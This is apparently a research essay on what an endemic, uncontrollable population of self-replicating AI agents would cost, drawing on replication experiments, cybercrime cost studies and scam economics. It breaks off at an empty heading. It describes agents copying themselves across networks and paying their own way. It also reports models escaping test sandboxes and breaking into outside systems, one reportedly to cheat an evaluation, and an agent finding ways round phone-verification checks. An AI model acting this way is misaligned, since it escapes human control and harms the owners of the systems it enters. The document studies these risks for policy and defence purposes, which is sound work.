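# The chronic costs of a rogue AI population that stays a nuisance

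## A rogue AI population that is contained but cannot be removed

A rogue AI is an AI agent that keeps running and acting when no person or organisation can direct it or switch it off. An agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions, such as running code or spending money, to carry out a task. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its tools and memory, and the size of a rogue AI population is the number of instances in it.

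Interest in rogue AI agents comes mostly from fear of catastrophe. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR all treat self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where people lose control of AI. In the milder nuisance scenario, a rogue AI population persists and does steady harm through fraud, stolen computing power and break-ins, but never threatens society as a whole. The population is endemic, like a disease that is always present at a roughly steady level because new cases replace those removed. No one has measured such a population, so estimates of its cost have to rest on cybercrime data, experiments with AI agents and arithmetic from stated assumptions.

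### Who is in control

Most AI-assisted crime falls outside the definition of rogue AI. A gang that uses an AI agent to write scam messages can redirect or stop the agent, and the police can arrest the gang. A botnet, a network of compromised devices controlled remotely without their owners' knowledge, also has an operator, but a rogue AI does not. This makes little difference to the victim, who loses the same thousand dollars either way, so cybercrime data can give some indication of the damage. It matters much more for the remedy, because there is nobody to arrest or deter. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security experts said human attackers with AI tools were the more immediate worry.

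The line between the two is not always clear. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. Someone might launch one for profit or as an open-ended experiment, then lose interest. Who controls it afterwards depends partly on who holds the money. If all the copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, the developer can hinder them by emptying it, but nobody can do this if each copy holds its own wallet. The paper also describes a mixed arrangement in which each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer. The developer would then profit from the population without being able to stop it, so it would still be rogue.

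### What a population needs in order to last

It needs somewhere to run, a way to cover its running costs, and copying that keeps up with removal. Qu and colleagues write the second requirement as

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is the revenue an agent can expect over some period and C_op is what it costs to operate over the same period. The largest items in C_op are usually servers and inference, which means running a trained model to produce output; tools, transaction fees and failed attempts add to it. Theft loosens this condition, because an agent on a stolen machine leaves the owner to pay for the electricity and the hardware.

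The requirement on copying is a race between two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working instances start, and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them. Strictly, the inequality describes a growing population. In the endemic case, the two rates are equal on average and the population stays level. The lineage can persist even if each instance is short-lived.

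How an agent copies itself affects both conditions. An agent built on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can copy the whole model along with itself. The largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy takes up about 119 gigabytes, and the experts in Live Science expected transfers on that scale to stand out on a monitored company network. An agent can instead copy only its text files (code, instructions, memory and keys) to a newly rented server and buy inference from a company that hosts a model. Qu and colleagues note that some of these companies already accept cryptocurrency. These copies are small and inconspicuous, but the company supplying the inference can cut them off. A population that is really hard to remove would probably need its own models, at least as a fallback.

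There is little evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their running costs. Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week. They also cite a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, so an agent with those earnings and costs would roughly break even. But they also cite a benchmark of freelance projects on which one of the best agents of 2025 completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. That result is old and almost certainly understates what current models can do. Their other doubts are less dated. Small errors accumulate over long stretches of work, and an agent that rewrites its own methods can break ones that worked.

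### Copying in the laboratory

There is much more evidence on copying. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, which tests whether a model can obtain resources, get hold of a model's parameters, install them on new machines and stay there. They tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. Three studies from 2026 show how much models have improved since.

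Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first of them in May. Air and colleagues instructed an agent to get into a second machine, which ran a web application with a deliberate weakness, and set up a working copy of an AI model there. No human helped after that instruction. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate, refusals excluded | Success rate, all runs |
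|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT could not, because their parameters stay on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The 81% success rate is best read as a guide to what open-weight models may achieve once they catch up. Progress had been fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs on the same test. The refusals offer little protection, since anyone can train them out of an open-weight model.

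For the population to last, the copies must also be able to copy themselves. When Air and colleagues set the copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to work on new targets, the success rate, again without refusals, was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third. At those rates, an instance would need 11 to 17 attempts on average to produce one successor. It might well have time for them, since a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes and the median company needs ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report they cite. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

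Finding suitable targets is the harder part. The test targets had no firewall, no intrusion detection and only one easily exploited weakness each, and the prompt specified which machine to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs, the chips that run large models. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

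Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Toronto, partly tested this in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, malware that copies itself from one machine to the next, around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines (Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices) and left it to operate on its own for seven days. Over 15 such runs, it gained control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, in chains of up to seven generations. Machines with a GPU ran the model and answered queries from those without one.

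The researchers helped the worm by giving the machines common, known weaknesses, so 20 out of 33 does not estimate what would happen on an ordinary company network. But they also gave the worm no way to hide. A real population would need to hide, and hiding might well improve its chances.

In Anthropic's October 2026 study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match it by the end of 2026. They expect a population on household devices to spread slowly, with a doubling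 time of days, and to be hard to shut down because it has no central point.

*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers split one model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and that it ran slowly. They tested copying on eight cloud computers configured to resemble such devices, and GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, wrote that "the experiment was engineered to succeed," objecting that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the researchers' instructions had told the agents to spread, and that the target machines required no password. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

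Kurtzer is right that this test provides little evidence about breaking in. The Toronto experiment provides better evidence, though it too used prepared targets. None of the three studies tested whether an agent could find defended machines on the open internet, pay its own costs and keep copying itself while people try to remove it, all at the same time.

In the TV box case, one instance occupied 15 devices, whereas in Toronto one running model served agents on several machines. A count of infected devices could therefore be far above or far below the number of instances.

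### How new the threat is

Bonifacic (2026), covering the Anthropic study in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, raised the more general objection that the threat is less novel than it seems, and there is a good case for that view. Worms have copied themselves without human help for decades. Guan and colleagues note that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017 and that NotPetya did more than $10 billion of damage later that year, both without AI. Worms have also long been able to infect each further system at almost no cost.

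An ordinary worm exploits a fixed set of weaknesses, so it stops spreading once people patch them. The Toronto worm worked out a separate approach for each machine, and it exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended. Patching still helps against such a worm, one machine at a time, but no single patch stops it. It is new mostly in how persistent it is, and the harms it causes are familiar, which makes them easier to estimate.

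### The break-ins of summer 2026

AI models have already broken into real systems without anyone intending it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did so to cheat on an evaluation, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. The institute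 had provided the internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A break-in of this kind falls far short of a self-sustaining population. In the incidents that Anthropic found, the models were working on an assigned exercise. None copied itself elsewhere, and the company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic could also shut the models down, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it discovered the problem.

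A persistent rogue population would need detection to be slow, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, although the earliest incident dated from April. Identity and payment checks also delayed Claude in one run without stopping it. Claude sought a phone number to register an account, tried several ways of getting funds to pay for it, and failed at all of them. It then found an email provider that did not ask for a number.

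### What "contained" and "ineradicable" assume

The best-known estimate of the size of a rogue population comes from the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario by a single author. In it, about 100,000 instances are at large, roughly 5,000 times as many copies as the Toronto worm made in an average run. Of these, 70%, or 70,000, try to earn or steal money. No experiment supports the 100,000 figure, but it is useful for calculations.

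"Ineradicable" means that defenders never remove instances faster than they copy themselves for long enough to eliminate them all. This assumes that vulnerable or rentable machines remain available, that open-weight models stay in circulation, and that no defender finds a method that works against all instances at once. The last assumption is the most doubtful. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a hypothetical internet where people release their own AI agents to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. Such agents might clear a population that human staff could not.

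"Contained" here means that the population's power is limited, not that the agents are confined to a laboratory. It assumes that the population stops growing well short of endangering society. Slow copying cannot guarantee this, because a population that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month. The limit has to come from outside the agents, whether from a shortage of usable hardware, victims and money or from defences that improve as the population grows.

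The two assumptions are in tension, because skill at breaking into systems, earning money and hiding makes a population harder both to remove and to contain. For the population to remain a nuisance, its agents must for years be capable enough to survive but not capable enough to escape containment, even as AI models keep improving. That range of capability may be narrow, or it may be wide if defenders gain from better models about as much as the rogue agents do. The experiments so far cannot settle which.

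Any estimate of the chronic cost assumes both that the rogue AI population stays contained and that it cannot be removed. If it can be removed, the yearly cost is replaced by the cost of a single clean-up. If containment fails, the losses are of a different kind, and cybercrime statistics cannot be used to estimate them. An annual cost for the nuisance scenario is also not a forecast, because getting an expected cost would require multiplying it by the probability of the scenario, which none of these studies estimates.

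## How the cost of online crime is counted

Any estimate of what a rogue AI population would cost has to start from the cost of online crime today, which nobody knows precisely. Published totals range from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, partly because they count different things.

### Four quantities

In 2011 Detica, part of the arms company BAE, estimated in a report for the British government that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year. The figure met wide disbelief, and the Ministry of Defence asked a group of researchers what was really known. Their answer, Anderson, Barton and colleagues' *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), separates four quantities:

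- Criminal revenue is what offenders take in, before they pay any expenses.
- Direct loss is the money, time and damage that a crime costs its victims. If someone types a password into a fake bank website, it includes the stolen money and the hours spent recovering the account.
- Indirect loss falls on society because the crime exists, whoever the victims are. Some people avoid online banking out of fear, for example, and banks keep branches open for them.
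- Defence cost covers prevention, detection and policing. It also includes side effects, such as an important email that a filter wrongly treats as spam.

To get the total cost to society, Anderson and colleagues add up direct loss, indirect loss and defence cost. They leave out criminal revenue because, in a theft, the direct loss already includes it. They also count the cost of botnets separately, since one botnet can serve many kinds of crime and its cost would otherwise be counted several times.

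Indirect loss is the hardest of these to estimate. Anderson and colleagues estimated what fear of card fraud costs British merchants by assuming that a capable firm turns away valid orders worth 2% of its online sales. Online shopping was about half of a £100 billion digital economy, so the loss came to £1 billion ($1.6 billion). They scaled this up to $20 billion worldwide, nearly five times their figure for online card fraud itself. The 2% is an educated guess. A survey had found that merchants rejected 4.3% of orders, but the company behind it sold fraud prevention.

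### The cost per person

Anderson and colleagues report their results as yearly amounts per citizen, averaged over everyone, not just victims. They are confident about little beyond the orders of magnitude.

| Type of crime | Example | Yearly loss per person | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional fraud, now filed online | Tax and welfare fraud | Low hundreds of dollars | Much less than the sums stolen |
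| Fraud that changed as it moved online | Payment card fraud | Tens of dollars | Defence about equal to losses; lost business several times higher |
| Purely computer-based crime | Fake antivirus software | Tens of cents for a common scam | At least ten times what offenders earn |

The study's abstract puts the middle category at "a few" dollars, but its conclusion puts it at a few tens. The 2019 repeat study, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, put it at tens of dollars. It found that the overall picture had changed little, even though phones had replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud. About half of all property crime now took place online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying them, had become significant, as had crimes involving cryptocurrency.

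Defence still cost more than the computer-based crimes it was meant to stop. The 2019 study puts the cost of defence in the tens of dollars per person, while *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton 2019), by one of the same researchers, gives a figure of about $100 for the original study. Rogue AI crime would fall mainly into the categories where the costs of defence and lost business exceed the amount stolen, so counting only stolen money would miss most of the cost.

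The categories are somewhat arbitrary. The cyber insurer Coalition points out that business email compromise could count as payment fraud or as a new computer crime. It also points out that better data on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, would raise the estimates. Ransomware losses of $10 billion would be nearly $1.30 per person worldwide, already more than "tens of cents".

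Both studies recommend spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals, because a few gangs are behind many of the incidents. With rogue AI there is no gang to catch, so society would have to rely more on the defences these studies rate as poor value.

### Spam

Spam is the best-documented case because researchers got inside the business. Some infiltrated botnets, and others placed test orders with online pharmacies that advertised through spam. The pharmacies numbered their orders in sequence, so the researchers could work out sales from the gaps between their own order numbers. Together, seven sales networks were taking more than 82,000 orders a month.

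*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. The externality ratio, the total cost to everyone else divided by what the offender gains, is therefore about 100 to 1.

The economist Joshua Gans went through the costs of spam in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*. Rao and Reiley assumed that a person spends five seconds on each spam message that gets past the filters. At $25 an hour, that is about 3.5 cents a message and $14 billion a year, which implies about 1.1 billion such messages a day. (Gans gives 900,000, which must be a slip, since it would yield only about $11 million a year.) Servers and filtering add roughly $6.5 billion.

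Gans thought one second per message was more realistic. That cuts the users' cost to $2.8 billion and the total to $9.3 billion, which gives a ratio of about 47. He also put the spammers' takings nearer $300 million, which lowers the ratio further to 31. A ratio of 100 is therefore a reasonable central figure for spam only if people lose five seconds per message.

The published abstract divides American costs by worldwide revenue, so using worldwide costs would instead raise the ratio. Other sources, including MIT Technology Review's *No One Knows How Much Cybercrime Really Costs* (2016), treat the $20 billion as a global cost.

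The ratio also depends on whether it uses revenue or profit. In an earlier version of the paper, Reiley and Rao's May 2012 working paper, society loses $100 for every dollar of profit to a spammer, whereas the published version uses gross revenue. According to Anderson and colleagues, operators of such pharmacies typically kept 10–20% of their gross revenue. At those margins, a loss of $100 per dollar of revenue would be $500 to $1,000 per dollar of profit.

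The ratio leaves out some benefits. Gans objected that it counts what businesses pay for spam protection but ignores what security firms gain. His objection holds for their profits, but most of the money pays for engineers and servers that could have been put to other uses. Buyers also benefit. Researchers who placed hundreds of pharmacy orders received all but a handful, and up to a third of revenue came from returning customers. Even if buyers valued the drugs at several times the price, their benefit would offset only a small part of a $20 billion cost.

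The ratio also doesn't include the spam that filters stop. Rao and Reiley calculated that without filters, people would receive 100 times as much spam and lose time worth over $1 trillion a year. They warned against taking this literally, because people would give up on email first. Gans preferred to think of the actual cost as the price of an email system in which strangers can write to you.

### From revenue to social cost

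If an externality ratio is known for each kind of crime, the cost of a rogue AI population follows from what it earns:

C = Σ Rᵢ × eᵢ

Here C is the yearly social cost, Rᵢ is the revenue from activity i, and eᵢ is the externality ratio for that activity. The formula is convenient because a population that pays its own way must earn at least enough revenue to cover its running costs.

The ratio varies widely between crimes. The figures below for card fraud and robbery are sums of components from Anderson and colleagues. The card fraud figures are based on the assumption that thieves receive everything victims lose.

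| Activity | Offender's gain | Cost to everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud | The sum stolen | Slightly more than the sum stolen | Just over 1 |
| Payment card fraud, worldwide, about 2010 | $9.2 billion | $41.6 billion | 4.5 |
| One robbery, UK, 2005 | £109 | £7,252 | 67 |
| Spam | $200 million | Almost $20 billion | 100 |

Anderson and colleagues declined to publish totals, because people tend to quote sums of good and bad estimates without the caveats. That warning applies to the card fraud row, where $30 billion of the cost is lost business of the kind estimated above. In the robbery row, distress accounts for £3,048 of the cost.

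Because of these differences, the cost to society depends as much on a population's mix of activities as on its income. A million dollars earned from card fraud would cost society about $4.5 million, while a million earned from spam would cost about $100 million.

The ratio also depends heavily on whose revenue is counted. Anderson and colleagues cite a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. Assigning a third of that spending to the botnet gives a ratio of about 120. Another botnet, Grum, earned nearly $3 million a year and sent almost 20% of all spam, according to MIT Technology Review. A fifth of $20 billion is $4 billion, so its ratio is over 1,300.

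The gap arises mainly because the $20 billion includes users' time and the $1 billion does not. The $3 million is also only the botnet operators' share, whereas Rao and Reiley's $200 million includes the merchants' takings. A rogue AI that ran the whole scheme, from sending the messages to collecting the payments, would receive the merchants' share as well, so the ratio of 100 is a better guide for it than 1,300.

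A more serious problem is that these ratios are averages. Companies already have filters and fraud departments, and they do not buy more because one more spammer has appeared. A small rogue population might therefore cost much less than the formula implies, while one that got past existing defences and forced everyone to replace them might cost much more. The formula is most reliable between these cases, where defence spending grows roughly in line with crime.

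### Stolen money and used-up resources

When a thief takes $1,000, the victim is $1,000 poorer and the thief is $1,000 richer. Economists call this a transfer. The afternoon the victim then spends on the phone to the bank is a loss from which nobody gains. If the thief's gain counts as a benefit, the net cost to society is R × (e − 1), where R is the criminals' revenue and e is the gross cost to society per dollar of that revenue. Subtracting the gain changes almost nothing for spam, but it lowers the ratio for card fraud from 4.5 to 3.5 and removes most of the measured cost of tax fraud.

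When a rogue AI steals money, no human thief enjoys it. If an agent steals $1,000 and spends it on rented servers, the hosting company receives the money, so at first sight this too is a transfer. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that when illicit pharmacies rent servers at the market price, the payment adds to the economy's output.

But the hosting company has to supply computing power in return for the $1,000. If electricity, staff and wear on the chips cost it $700 (an invented figure), running the agent has used up $700 worth of resources, and only the company's $300 profit is a transfer. If computing power is scarce, the loss is closer to the full $1,000, because another customer would have paid that much to use the same servers for something useful. If the servers would otherwise have stood idle, the loss is mostly electricity.

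Unless the agents' own interests count, nearly everything they spend on computing is therefore a real loss to society. Money in an agent's wallet uses up no resources until the agent spends it, but over the years a population that supports itself must spend most of what it earns. So it is reasonable to use the full ratio e, although this slightly overstates the loss because it includes the suppliers' profits.

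### Why published totals disagree

Official records tend to be too low because many victims never report the crime. This affects the FBI's yearly totals, which are based on complaints. Some losses have no official figure. When a British MP asked what fake government websites had cost the state in stolen tax refunds, the Treasury replied that the tax authority had no estimate.

Surveys can reach victims who never went to the police, but they tend to overstate losses. Florêncio and Herley explain why in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each reported dollar becomes $200,000 in the national estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. Errors do not cancel out, because reported losses can't fall below zero but have no upper limit.

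The US Federal Trade Commission's surveys of identity theft show how much a few answers can change an estimate. The estimated cost fell from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then jumped to $54 billion in 2008. For the 2006 estimate, the commission discarded two of about 5,000 answers, including one that claimed a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property". Those two answers would have added $37.3 billion, bringing the total to about $53 billion, in line with the other years. The apparent dip may therefore reflect more careful checking rather than a fall in crime.

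A large gap between the mean and median loss is a warning sign that a few people account for most of the total. In one 2007 survey of phishing, the median victim lost $200 and the mean loss was $857. Estimates for rare crimes are even less reliable because surveys include so few victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one survey of 4,000 people contained about three phishing victims. If victims are also five times as likely as others to answer, the estimated crime rate will be about five times too high.

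Florêncio and Herley conclude that such surveys cannot be trusted at all. That seems too sweeping for the larger and better-designed ones, but it is a good reason to distrust any survey that does not publish its median.

The largest headline figures have an even weaker basis. *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031* (Braue, 2025) repeats a prediction by the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost $10.5 trillion in 2025. In *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (2021), Gary Warner traced this series of figures to a 2014 World Economic Forum report, which warned that new regulation in response to worsening attacks could slow innovation and cost the economy about $3 trillion. Warner reads that number as a possible loss of future growth, spread over six years.

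A Microsoft blog post then described the $3 trillion as the economic cost of cybercrime. Cybersecurity Ventures treated it as the cost for 2015 alone and doubled it to $6 trillion for 2021, citing growth in the number of internet users. It listed eleven kinds of damage that the total supposedly covered, from stolen money to harmed reputations, but it did not add them up to get the total. Its forecast for ransomware, a leading concern, was $20 billion, or 0.33% of the $6 trillion.

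A firm that sells security has an interest in high estimates of what cybercrime costs. Morgan (2020) recounts in *McAfee Vastly Underestimates the Cost of Cybercrime* that the antivirus company McAfee put the cost of cybercrime in 2008 at over $1 trillion and later cut its estimate to $300 billion after criticism. Morgan, who edits Cybersecurity Ventures' reports, thinks the original figure was right.

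The best recent estimate comes from *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (2026), by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The paper reviews 27 existing estimates and builds a new one from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and data on security spending. It estimates that individuals lose about $200 billion a year, businesses lose or spend another $200 billion on attacks and their aftermath, and additional spending on defence comes to about $100 billion. The total is $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

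The $500 billion estimate comes to roughly $60 for each person in the world. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations and other indirect losses, so the full social cost could be well above that. But two of the estimate's three parts come from surveys in rich countries, scaled up to the world, and Florêncio and Herley's objections still apply.

### Added crime and displaced crime

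Even a perfect count of the crimes rogue agents commit would not give the cost of having them around, because some of those crimes would have happened anyway. If an agent empties a bank account that a human gang would have emptied the following week, the victim is hardly worse off because of the agent. If rogue AI crime costs C in total, and a share d of it replaces human crime, the added cost is roughly (1 − d) × C.

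There is some reason to think d would be well above zero. The 2019 study describes crime over the preceding decade as moving online instead of falling, so online crime can rise with little change in total crime. Anderson and colleagues also doubted that removing counterfeit drugs from the market would save much on spam filters, because spammers would find something else to advertise. By the same logic, new spammers who displace old ones would add little to the cost of filtering.

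Rogue agents with low running costs might add crime by pursuing the many potential victims whom human criminals ignore because the likely takings do not justify the hours. Even if rogue agents only replaced human offenders, they could raise defence costs, since defences would have to make up for the lack of arrests. Using a single value of d for all costs is therefore too simple, and no one has measured d for any of them.

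The damage done by a rogue AI population would be hard to measure, even after the fact. GovAI concludes that cybercrime data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase due to AI, even though a rise of 20% would mean an extra $100 billion a year. A rogue population that did $10 billion of damage a year would add 2% to GovAI's central estimate, well within the margin of error. Better AI defences might hide the increase further by reducing other crime at the same time. GovAI suggests watching for more specific signs, such as AI-generated code in malware samples and changes in the number of people employed by fraud operations. These could show that AI was doing more of the work, but telling a rogue agent from one with a human operator would still require investigating the individual case.

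## Scams that need no human labour

Most online scams pass through five stages: contact with many people, replies from some of them, a conversation to win their trust, payment, and cash-out, in which the scammer turns the money into something spendable. Contact has cost almost nothing since email arrived. Most of the labour goes into the conversation, and much of the rest into payment and cash-out.

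Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, found this pattern in romance-baiting scams, in which scammers build a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and talked to them. The other 13% were managers and specialists, who took over to extract the money and also ran the laundering and the technical systems. SC Media reports that the request for money comes after about 60 exchanges.

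An AI agent could hold conversations with the people who reply to scam emails for the price of inference. *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) argued that this matters more than better-written emails, because scammers already get enough replies but lack the time to work on everyone who sends one.

### Why scammers turn most people away

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, models the scammer's choice of whom to talk to. Suppose a share d of people would eventually pay. Each of them brings a net gain G, and a conversation with anyone else loses its cost, C. Talking to everyone is profitable only if

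d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people would pay, the scam makes money only when the net gain from a victim is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation.

When talking to everyone would lose money, a scammer has to pick the likeliest targets. Herley models a scammer who can tell people who would pay from those who would not 90% of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a victim as a failed conversation costs. If 10% of people would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of those who would. If only 1% would pay, that share falls to 34%, so a tenfold drop in potential victims cuts the number of actual victims about 24-fold. The scammer misses the rest because finding them would cost too much.

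This would explain why scammers keep mentioning Nigeria, which appeared in 51% of the emails in one online collection. A more plausible story would draw more replies, but mostly from people who would back out before paying. An absurd story puts those people off before the scammer spends any time on them. Herley inferred this from the model, not from scammers' own accounts, but the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed described similar screening. Workers asked about a target's job, family and investment experience in the first few conversations, and dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or stayed doubtful.

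### Five cents a conversation

Suppose, for illustration, that a conversation costs $15 in labour and one in 100 ends in a payment. A hundred conversations cost $1,500, so the scam must take at least $1,500 from each victim to break even. If each conversation instead costs $0.05 in inference, the break-even payment falls to $5. (Herley's G is net of the cost of the successful conversation, so it only has to cover the other 99.)

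| Conversations that succeed | Break-even loss per victim at $15 | Break-even loss per victim at $0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $150 | $0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,500 | $5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $15,000 | $50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $150,000 | $500 |

Five cents is plausible for a short exchange. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of about three cents per person for searching the web, writing a profile and composing one email. Weeks of chat would cost more. The agent may also have to pay for social media profiles, which Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up with bought identities, at $70 to $100 each. Assuming a platform bans such a profile after 100 conversations, each conversation would cost another $0.70 to $1, and the break-even loss at a 1% success rate would rise from $5 to between $75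 and $105. That is still far below $1,500, but most of the agent's costs would then come from getting past identity checks.

The $15 figure is also open to doubt. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI models. Those interviews ended in 2025, and inference has become much cheaper since. In any case, the comparison matters only to a gang that can choose between trafficked labour and AI, and a rogue AI has no forced workers.

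When conversations cost less, a scammer can also afford more failures. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000. At $20 a conversation, Herley's example, that is a loss of $20,000, and many scammers would run out of money before their first success. At five cents a conversation, the loss is $50.

Without labour to pay for, a scam can profit from small sums. A scammer who needs $1,500 from each victim has no use for someone with only $200 to lose, but one such victim a week would more than cover the $168 it costs to run the system cited by Qu and colleagues. Speaking a small language also offers less protection, because nobody has to find and train workers who speak it. The compounds already use ChatGPT to write in Arabic, Cantonese and Portuguese, among other languages. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard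 to catch* (2025) notes that people can no longer spot scams by their clumsy grammar.

People who would fall only for an unusual story are also at more risk. In one of Herley's examples, potential victims divide into 20 groups, each vulnerable to a different scam. The scammer catches one-seventeenth as many people as if a single scam worked on everyone, because too few people are vulnerable to each scam to justify the effort. An agent could try a different story on each person with little extra effort. In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar makes a similar point about people who feel safe because they would never believe the Nigerian prince story.

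Herley's equations also give a rough estimate of how many more people an agent would bother. If 1% of people would pay and the cost of a conversation falls 300-fold, as in the drop from $15 to $0.05, the most profitable plan is to talk to more than 80% of everyone, up from 1.6%. That plan catches nearly all the potential victims, up from 34%. The number of victims roughly triples, while the number of people drawn into conversations rises about fiftyfold. As with spam, much of the added harm would be time lost by people who never pay.

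### Experiments with phishing

Phishing is the use of messages that seem to come from a trusted sender to get people to click a link or give up a password. In the best-known early test of AI-written phishing, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026; preprint December 2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. With about 25 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the AI and the experts.

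Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test during a security training exercise for 7,741 employees of a German university. Small open-weight models searched the web for information linked to each person's email address and wrote a tailored email. These emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.9% for generic emails and 24.2% for emails that a senior security researcher tailored by hand.

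The comparison with generic emails probably overstates the effect of the AI's tailoring. Most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online, and who may use email differently from the others. Among employees with public information, generic emails had click rates between 3.3% and 7.6%, depending on the subgroup. That suggests tailoring roughly doubled the click rate instead of almost tripling it.

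The handwritten emails worked best but took far more labour. The researcher spent 11 hours and 40 minutes writing 100 of them and got 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The automated emails cost about 30 cents per click. Click rates in real attacks could be higher, since the university had warned its staff to expect phishing and a rogue AI might run a more capable model.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured readers' impressions of phishing emails rather than clicks. Readers rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts as somewhat more realistic than a comparison set of phishing emails, and they were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personal.

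### Experiments with longer conversations

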